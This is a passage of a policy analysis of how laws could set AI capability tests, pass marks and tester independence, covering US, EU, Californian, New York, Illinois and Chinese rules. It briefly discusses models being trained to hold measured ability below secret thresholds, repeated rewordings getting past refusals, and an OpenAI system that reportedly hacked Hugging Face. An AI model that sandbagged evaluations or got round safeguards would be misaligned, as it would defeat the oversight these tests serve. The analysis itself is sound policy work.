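The United States has gone much further towards secrecy. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, can voluntarily give the government early access.

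The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House did not publish the framework, although the framework itself is not classified. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the White House also did not say when companies would start using it.

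An agency can act fast. The American agencies had 60 days, whereas Europe's standards bodies gave themselves more than a year to finish drafts that were already late. The agencies had an easier task, because they didn't have to win agreement from dozens of experts or publish the result. Still, an agency that maintains its own benchmark can replace a saturated test without an amendment to the statute.

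There are good reasons to keep test tasks and thresholds secret. Developers cannot train a model to fail tasks they have never seen, or hold its measured ability just below a threshold they don't know. Publishing a detailed benchmark for serious cyberattacks could also help attackers. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

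The classified threshold is a rule in the sense that it is set in advance, but it lacks the advantage that Kaplow sees in rules, because a developer cannot tell from the order whether its next model will be covered. The developer can ask, and with perhaps 30 frontier releases a year, the agencies could answer each developer individually. But the public would still be unable to check whether two similar models got the same answer.

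Errors are also harder to find in a classified benchmark. The public knows about the router error in AISI's "Zero Energy" range and can judge AISI's defence of the result, but it might never learn of a similar error in a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA Director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres that do not depend on developers' money.

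Secrecy can also favour insiders. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, which smaller competitors may not have seen. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that plaintiffs sued federal agencies in September amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. These allegations are not evidence of corruption, but they are hard to refute while the framework is unpublished.

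These objections would be much more serious under a binding duty. The framework is voluntary, so a developer that misjudges a secret threshold has broken no law. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers of covered models to submit to NSA reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

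Under that bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for the covered models. If those regulations defined coverage by a secret test score, a developer could break the law without being able to know it. If they used a public criterion, such as the amount of computation used in training, the developer would know that it had to submit its model, even if the NSA kept its test tasks secret. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors would need to reintroduce it.

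### Publishing the procedure and withholding the tasks

An agency can publish how it tests models without publishing the tasks, so secrecy conflicts less with knowable law than it appears to under the American framework. Similarly, driving examiners publish what a learner must be able to do but not the route of the test.

US agencies already use this approach in some of their work. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme that evaluates models on data it withholds from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The institute's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI), also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses.

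Scale withholds DualChem's data so that developers cannot train on it, but has described what the questions cover, who wrote and reviewed them, and how about 30 frontier models performed. The best models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. FedScoop also reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. A developer can therefore learn what DualChem measures and why a regulator might worry about the result, but cannot prepare for particular questions.

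A statute could give an agency a similar task:

*The agency shall publish its test procedure, including the tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rules. It shall keep the test tasks confidential. Each procedure expires after 12 months unless the agency reviews and renews it.*

The first sentence tells developers what to expect, and the second makes it harder to train for the test. The expiry date forces the agency to notice when a test has become too easy or is faulty. Under the costs assumed earlier, writing a new procedure every year would bring the ten-year total to $65 million, $19 million more than an open-ended standard. That extra cost is small if the tests catch even one seriously dangerous model.

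Keeping the tasks confidential takes care, because a model usually runs on its developer's servers, where the developer could read every prompt the testers send. The Code's clauses on external evaluators forbid signatories from storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. An American statute would need a similar ban. The agency would also have to replace tasks regularly, since each use gives someone another chance to see them.

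The clause is weakest when an agency lacks the staff or political backing to renew its procedure, because developers would then have no prescribed method. The law should therefore also impose a general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation, so that developers must still test properly if the procedure expires, though under a vaguer obligation.

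## Writing a pass mark into law

Unless the law attaches a consequence to the test result, a developer can follow the prescribed procedure, record an alarming result and still release the model. A pass mark prohibits the release of a model that fails the test. If the law sets a trigger threshold instead, a developer whose model reaches it may release the model only after carrying out further duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing its safeguards.

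Lawmakers also have to choose whether to limit capability or remaining risk. A capability limit applies to what the model can do, usually with its safeguards off. A limit on remaining risk applies to the harm people could still do with the model once refusals, filters and checks on users are in place. If a model can attack a corporate network, but its safeguards stop every tester from getting it to try, it breaks a capability limit but satisfies a limit on remaining risk.

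Executive Order 14409 uses capability only to trigger its voluntary review and expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Other designs go further, including China's security assessment for chatbots and similar services and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

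| Design | Status | What it limits | Who draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Remaining risk, with capability tiers as a guide | Each developer |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Remaining risk | The developer, then a court |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Replaced before taking effect | Remaining risk | The developer, then a court |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | No result, only refusal to take part | Nobody |
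| American AI Security Act | Bill | Whatever the NSA objects to | The NSA, model by model |
| China's security assessment | In force | Mostly the content of answers | A standards committee |

### Limits that developers set for themselves

The Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, requires each developer that signs it to set its own pass mark. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each of the main dangers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may develop, release or use the model only if it has decided that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

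The developer also has to describe in advance which safeguards each tier requires, so reaching a tier triggers those safeguards. Release then depends on the developer's judgement of the remaining risk.

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, for improvements after the assessment, and for people getting round the safeguards, but the Code requires only that its size be "appropriate". Suppose two developers consider a model unacceptable if it succeeds in half its attempts at a simulated network attack. One leaves a wide margin and sets its limit at 25%, while the other sets its limit at 45%. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten, as Claude Mythos Preview did in April, would be over the first developer's limit and under the second's.

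An official can easily check that a developer has defined tiers and included a margin. Measure 7.2 also requires a detailed written justification for going ahead, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is useful because if a developer wrote "no public method defeats our filters", the AI Office would know to review the decision once such a method was published. Deciding whether the tiers were appropriate and the risk acceptable still requires judgement.

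A developer can also change its limits. Measure 1.3 allows it to update the framework that sets them, as long as it records how and why it made each change and sends the AI Office the new text within five business days. The developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before release, when it may well have already seen the test results. These clauses do not plainly forbid raising a limit that a model has just exceeded, although the developer would have to explain the change in writing to the AI Office, which can fine it.

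### Bans on "unreasonable risk"

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the pass mark in the bill itself. It would have banned the release of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

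The ban was less definite than its dollar figure made it look. The bill specified how large the harm had to be, but not how likely it had to be. A developer whose model had a one in 10,000 chance of enabling such an attack could not have learned from the bill whether that risk was unreasonable.

An earlier draft relied more on capability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes provisions for models with "hazardous capabilities". A "limited duty exemption" would have freed developers from many duties if they could give reasonable assurance that a model had no such capabilities. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* lists removing that exemption among its amendments. Removing it was probably right, since a model's failure to show an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks that ability. The final text instead had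 developers test for unreasonable risk with a procedure that took safeguards into account "as appropriate".

SB 1047 would have set an open-ended standard and left each developer to write definite rules in its own safety protocol. The protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. But a developer that followed all its own rules could still have broken the ban, because a court might have found the remaining risk unreasonable.

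New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, omits the ban and lowers the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

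It would have been hard to enforce in time to prevent harm. Harm done by a criminal using a model counted only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor, the criminal's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could have prevented the harm. To stop a release, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that harm meeting all three conditions was likely enough, before any had occurred.

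Such wording has two advantages. It contains no score that could become a target for training, and it covers dangers that nobody has yet built a test for. Some drafters still prefer it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside organisations would assess whether a developer's practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill would change who makes the judgement without making the standard any more specific.

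### Two federal bills

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would ban the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would also have to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. The fine would be at least $1 million per day of violation.

The U.S. Senate text would require developers to submit their models for testing, but it doesn't require any particular result. The department would test the model and give the developer a formal report on its risks. The developer could release the model right away even if the report was terrible. Refusing to take part would be illegal even if the model was harmless, and the penalty would be a ban on releasing it.

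Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority over developers, but calls it a de facto regulatory scheme because of the penalty for withholding information. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Lawmakers would therefore see results from real models before choosing a pass mark. Until then, officials could learn that a model was dangerous but would have no power under this bill to stop it.

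An older Senate bill, now defunct, would have gone further by creating a federal review office and prohibiting the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

The American AI Security Act would attach consequences to test results without defining a passing result in advance. MeriTalk reports that after the NSA reviewed a model, the developer would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before release. In effect, the NSA would set a separate pass mark for each model after testing it. A developer could not plan for that mark while training the model, but would learn it before release rather than from a judge afterwards.

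If the NSA does not finish its review in time, the bill allows the developer to release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in a proposal for mandatory review by CAISI, where the evaluator could not block release. It says the gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The same applies to the NSA. If developers released 30 models a year and each review took the full 60 days the bill allows, the NSA would need to run about five reviews at a time. With staff for only three, it could finish about 18 a year, and developers could release the other 12 models without a completed review.

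If a late review blocked release instead, officials could keep a product off the market indefinitely by doing nothing, whether because they lacked staff or because they disliked the company. A compromise would let the developer supply an unreviewed model only to vetted customers until the review is complete, and would pause the review deadline while the developer owed the agency information.

### China's numerical marks

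China already applies numerical pass marks to generative AI. Rules from 2023 require providers to complete a security assessment if their services have "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). These providers must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set the numbers in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* of February 2024. A provider had to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. A national standard on the same subject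 took effect in November 2025.

Luck has little influence on a test of 1,000 questions. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time will pass the 90% mark about 99 times in 100, and a model at 88% will fail about 97 times in 100. Ten runs on a simulated network cannot distinguish between models nearly as precisely.

But the assessment is mainly about content. Its list of risks covers banned political material, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and similar problems. It doesn't measure whether a model can take over a network or guide someone through making a pathogen. A numerical mark suits this purpose partly because a forbidden answer is itself what the Chinese authorities want to prevent, whereas a score on a cyber range is only a proxy for the attacks that a Western legislature worries about.

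The marks would also be too lenient for the most serious dangers. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for a weapon recipe, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 14 wordings then has about an even chance of success. The pair of refusal limits is still worth borrowing, because it stops a provider from passing the safety test with a model that refuses nearly everything.

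### Errors on both sides of the mark

Any pass mark will sometimes stop a safe model and sometimes let a dangerous one through. Suppose developers submit 40 models, 4 of them dangerous, and a test catches 70% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. On average, the test would miss 1.2 of the 4 dangerous models and wrongly stop 3.6 of the 36 safe ones.

On average, the pass mark stops 6.4 models, more than half of them safe, and lets 1.2 dangerous ones through. If the results for the four dangerous models are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 76%.

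A regulator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The table shows this trade-off at different pass marks, assuming that the scores of safe and dangerous models form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Mark | Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 96.5% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
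| Original | 70% | 90% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Strict | 90% | 70% | 0.4 | 10.8 |
| Very strict | 99% | 30% | 0.04 | 25 |

Moving from the original mark to the strict one blocks another 0.8 dangerous models and another 7.2 safe ones, or nine safe models for each dangerous one. The next step blocks about 40 safe models for each dangerous one. A regulator can't choose between these rows on technical grounds alone, because the choice depends on how bad each error is.

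Suppose one dangerous release in ten leads to an accident costing $10 billion. Each dangerous release then has an expected cost of $1 billion, and the strict mark is worth adopting if wrongly stopping a safe model costs less than about $110 million. A leading developer could easily lose more than that if it went months without its newest product. If crossing the mark only obliges the developer to run another $1 million of tests, the strict mark is clearly worth adopting, and even the very strict one is worthwhile. The same test can therefore justify a strict mark for requiring more tests and a much more lenient mark for banning release.

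A trigger also gives the regulator a second chance to be right. Under the strict mark, an average of 3.6 dangerous models and 10.8 safe ones would go on to a follow-up test. If the follow-up catches 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones, the two stages together miss about 0.8 dangerous models and wrongly stop 1.1 safe ones. Both figures are better than the original test's. The calculation assumes that the tests fail for unrelated reasons. If the testers used the same poor harness both times, a dangerous model that passed the first test would probably pass the second too.

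These percentages are assumptions, and nobody knows the real ones for dangerous-capability tests. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need a good number of models already known to be dangerous. The results also depend on what share of models are dangerous. If only 1 of the 40 were dangerous, the original test would stop about 4.6 models on average, and 85% of those would be safe.

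### Whether scores track harm

A pass mark also relies on the assumption that models with higher scores are more dangerous in the world. The best direct evidence in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, either with large language models or with only the internet. Together, their tasks imitated the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

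Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI systems were already outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge by then, so a pass mark on such a test could have blocked the release of models that gave novices no detectable help in completing the sequence.

The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. With nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. AI help could therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

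The participants were novices, so the result is little guide to what a trained biologist could do with the same help. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared. No comparable laboratory trial has yet covered the models of 2026. Such a trial takes half a year from laboratory to publication, and perhaps 30 models come out each year, so a legislature could not sensibly make release depend on one.

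Test scores measure potential harm more directly in cybersecurity. A model that attacks a simulated network runs the same kinds of commands it would use on a real one, and nobody has to carry out its instructions by hand. In July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* cites the attack among the reasons for growing worry about AI. If lawmakers wanted to try a numerical pass mark, cybersecurity would be the better place to start, though most simulated networks still lack active defenders.

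### How developers judge their own thresholds

Developers already apply their own thresholds, and they rarely rely on a single score. OpenAI's safety framework has a level called Critical for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It rated Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began to release the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers was to have the full cyber capabilities.

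The Critical level, the highest cyber rating in OpenAI's framework, therefore triggered additional controls, after which OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable. A statute that made a rating below Critical the pass mark would have kept Astra off the market. Whether that would have been better depends on how well the controls hold, which the rating does not measure.

Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds also leave room for judgement. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 help with novel ones that could do far more damage. Anthropic has applied stricter protections to its most capable models since May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a predecessor of the CB-1 threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors",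 but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Both statements can be true, because a model can give experts significant help without enabling them to create a new kind of weapon. But the company that set the pass mark also had a product to sell, and an official with the same evidence might have set it differently.

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for precautions. It makes the developer prepare for a danger while the evidence is still unclear, and it removes the advantage of testing badly, since a weak test rules out very little. If a law used the same standard to ban releases, it would soon block every highly capable model, because testers can almost never prove that an ability is absent.

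### The case for a mark in law

Without a legal pass mark, the company that profits from a release also scores the test and decides what score is good enough. It may do this honestly for years, then fall behind a competitor and have a reason to lower the mark. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements, subject to certain conditions, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Every company can reason this way, and each can lower its standards in response to the others. A mark that binds all of them would let a cautious developer hold a model back without losing customers to a less cautious domestic rival.

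Governments can also intervene without written criteria. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted 19 days and that the government's review process had no published criteria at the time.

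De Mooy wants a public threshold to trigger the review of AI models, like those in older export controls. For decades, those controls have used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Her argument supports a published trigger more than a published pass mark, but the events of June strengthen the case for both, because Anthropic could have planned for and challenged a bad rule more easily than an unexplained order.

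### The case against

A pass mark based on capability can also block defensive uses. For example, a ban on models that are good at finding software flaws would keep them from hospitals and banks as well as criminals. A limit on remaining risk avoids this in principle, because the developer can give the full model to vetted defenders and a restricted one to everyone else. But remaining risk is much harder to quantify.

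A law could set a minimum time that skilled testers must need to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI's red-teamers needed six hours with GPT-5.5, so a 40-hour minimum would have required OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards on the version they tested. But the result depends heavily on who does the testing, because a better team, or the same team with a better AI assistant, might need only an hour.

A pass mark can also protect the models that meet it, because developers will present a pass as official proof of safety. Lawmakers could add a provision that passing is no defence to a negligence claim, which lawyers would notice but customers probably would not.

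A fixed pass mark can also become outdated. A relative mark needs no rewriting, and the Code of Practice contains one. A developer does not have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. This threshold rises automatically as open-weight models improve, so one reckless release would relax the limit for every developer. That is reasonable for protection against theft, since thieves gain little from a model weaker than one they can download for free. But if the same threshold were a condition of release, it would reward whichever developer released first.

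Carvao worries more about the institution running the tests than about the pass mark. He thinks the core case for testing before release is defensible, but warns that without narrow limits a safety review can gradually become a licensing regime. He notes that in China such review also serves industrial strategy and political control, and he wants an American version to have statutory limits, clear standards, deadlines, appeal rights and protection from political interference. These safeguards support a definite pass mark over official discretion, provided the mark covers only a few named dangers.

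### What a legislature could defend now

For models that stay on their developers' servers, the evidence supports a numerical trigger but not yet a numerical ban. The tests' error rates are unknown, scores are only loosely linked to harm, at least in biology, and the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. With a strict trigger, wrongly flagging a safe model does little harm, and missing a dangerous one is not much worse than it would be under a ban.

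Open-weight models are a stronger candidate for a pass mark, because their developers cannot correct a mistake after release. A clause for one danger could read:

*No developer shall publish the parameters of a model that completes the simulated attack in any of 30 attempts, unless the agency finds that equally capable models are already freely available.*

The ban would still stop some models whose benefits outweigh their dangers, and it would not bind foreign developers who publish elsewhere. The exception has the same weakness as any relative mark, but without the exception the ban would keep restricting domestic developers after it had stopped protecting anyone.

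For everything else, lawmakers could take the Code's idea of self-set limits and make it firmer:

*Before testing a model, the developer shall file with the agency, for each danger named in this Act, the test result at which it will withhold the model. It shall not release a model that reaches that result, and shall not relax the limit for that model once testing has begun.*

The developer could file a limit on capability or on safeguards, such as the 40 hours of expert work. An official could check compliance by comparing the filing date with the test date and the result with the limit. The developer could no longer relax its limit after a bad result on the grounds that it had been too cautious.

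A developer could evade the clause by filing a limit that no model would ever reach. In response, the agency could publish all the limits side by side, which would embarrass a developer with an unusually high one, or set a ceiling in an annex after seeing several years of filings and results. A developer could also evade the clause less obviously, by choosing a test that keeps its model under the limit. A limit of three successes in ten means little if the developer also picks the network, sets up the harness and decides what counts as a success.

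## Who must test and how independent the tester must be

Lawmakers first have to set the threshold that determines which developers the duty covers. A developer that picks, runs and scores its own test can favour its model at each step. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by having someone else do the testing.

### Which developers the law covers

The usual triggers for a duty to test are computing power, the developer's finances and measured capability. Computing power is the most definite, because a developer plans it before training starts and can count it afterwards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California and New York. Further training through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting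 its training into stages.

A computing threshold misses capable models that took little computation to train. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 next year and a third of that the year after. The law would then cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but not one that reached it two years later.

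Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the bill's thresholds at least every two years. This official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but could only raise the thresholds. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a computing threshold, so the official could not make the change that the bill's own criteria would most often justify.

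Revenue is also easy to check, because companies keep accounts. Illinois applies its heavier duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that earned $100 million in 2028 and $2 billion in 2029 would not face those duties until 2030, and a laboratory that relied on investors' money might never face them. The FRONTIER Act adds a criterion based on AI development spending and sorts developers into tiers.

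| Developers above 10^26 operations | Financial trigger | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, "large" | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months | The same audit, plus a licensed body's assessment at least every six months |

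A developer must pass both financial tests to count as large, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI and sold nothing would be neither large nor very large. Changing "and" to "or" between the two tests would cover it. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defends the spending test as a way to cover only a handful of companies and spare startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Even with the change, the computing threshold would still exclude companies that have never trained a frontier model.

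A trigger based on measured capability tracks the danger most closely. But someone has to test the model to find out whether the duty to test applies, and a developer that tests badly may wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Capability therefore works better as a second trigger that adds duties once a test result exists.

Lawmakers could use computing power alone to decide who must test, because even a small developer can afford a basic test such as AISI's simulated network attack. They could reserve expensive outside assessments for companies with large budgets. A regulator also needs the power to name individual models, since an efficient model can be highly capable and still fall below the computing threshold. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model below its threshold if the model's capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it.

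### Testing a model and auditing a company

An auditor checks whether a developer followed its safety plan, which is different from testing the developer's model. Illinois requires only the audit. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

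The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. A developer whose plan promises only a 50-question quiz can get a clean audit by running it, even if the model can help design a pathogen. A developer that promised ten demanding tests and ran nine would get a worse audit.

An audit can catch problems that a test of the model would miss. An auditor with access to the logs can compare them with the developer's test record and discover that staff left out failed safeguard tests, or that they tested an earlier version of the model than the one released. An audit is therefore more useful where the law specifies what the record must contain.

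The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to undergo a similar audit. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their plans and protections are adequate. The bill treats them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A team that can test a model for hacking ability has no special skill in estimating the model's economic value.

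The licensed organisation could run its own tests, because the developer would have to give it timely access to systems, staff and unredacted records. The bill does not expressly require the organisation to test anything, but the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for these assessments and could include testing among them.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft of the bill that would have required every large developer to retain a licensed organisation for both audits and assessments. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to that draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The July bill still requires an audit for all large developers but limits licensed assessment to the top tier.

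### Who could do the testing

Four kinds of tester are available to a legislature, and each is weak somewhere.

| Tester | Expertise | Access | Security clearance | Capacity | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Knows the model best | Full | Uncommon | Largest | Employer profits from release |
| Evaluator the developer hires | Often specialised | Whatever the contract allows | Uncommon | Small | Wants the next contract |
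| Licensed private body | Depends on the licence | Whatever the law requires | Possible | Mostly still to be built | Has clients to keep |
| Government institute | Strong on cyber and weapons | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | Yes | Limited by its budget | Answers to politicians |

*Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. The Forum's members have an interest in that conclusion, but the argument has some merit. Internal teams know their systems deeply, and OpenAI discovered why an outside organisation's harness was lowering its model's puzzle scores. An outsider who starts without that knowledge may well use a worse set-up and find less.

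The law can avoid this by requiring the developer to test first and hand its best set-up to the evaluator. The evaluator, which has no product to sell, then repeats the work, tries what the developer did not, and scores the result. This costs more than a single round of testing, but much of the cost is in building the set-up, which would only have to be done once.

### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

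The first draft of Europe's Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The draft named the AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers. In March 2025 CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments.

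The European Commission's final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) still requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own teams (Appendix 3.5). Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one.

To use the second exemption, a developer has to search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it appoints nobody, it has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. An official can easily check how long a call stayed open, but it is harder to judge whether the developer really could not find a suitable evaluator, because the developer writes the call, sets the fee and decides who is qualified. A company that offered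 a low fee and harsh confidentiality terms could truthfully report that no suitable evaluator had accepted.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since a strict duty could stop every release if the few good evaluators were busy. But a regulator could close most of the gap it leaves by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and granting the exemption only when all of them have declined a standard contract. The Code already lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help with external testing.

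Appendix 3.4 covers the people and resources needed for a test. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, experience designing a recognised test, or three years of work in the field. The testing team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning, its internal signals, the raw scores it gives to possible next words, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must also supply relevant information about training data and past results, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

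This is the most useful list of testers' needs in any of these texts, though the words "adequate" and "appropriate" leave much of it open-ended. The staffing requirement is weak when a developer uses an outside evaluator, because the developer may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff, and an evaluator that wants the contract has an incentive to give that assurance.

### Choice, payment, access and publication

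Under the Code's definition, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. A definition based only on shared ownership would be weaker, because it would let the developer choose and pay the evaluator and bar it from disclosing its findings. However, the Code sets no threshold for when fees create financial dependence. An evaluator is probably independent if it earns 5% of its income from one developer, but probably not if it earns 80%.

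A drafter can be more precise by asking who chooses the tester, who pays, who controls access and who may publish.

| | Chooses | Pays | Controls access | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Developer | Not specified | Developer, which must make it "adequate" | Evaluator controls its own findings |
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer, but not according to the result | Developer must open all necessary materials, but may restrict note-taking and copying | Developer, with redactions |
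| FRONTIER Act assessment | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer, under conflict-of-interest regulations still to be written | Developer, and the report must describe any limits | Developer, but officials receive the report when it does |

Illinois law is strict about payment but much weaker on publication. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and state officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. A developer that redacted an embarrassing page as a trade secret would have to describe and justify the redaction, but the law gives officials no express right to read the page.

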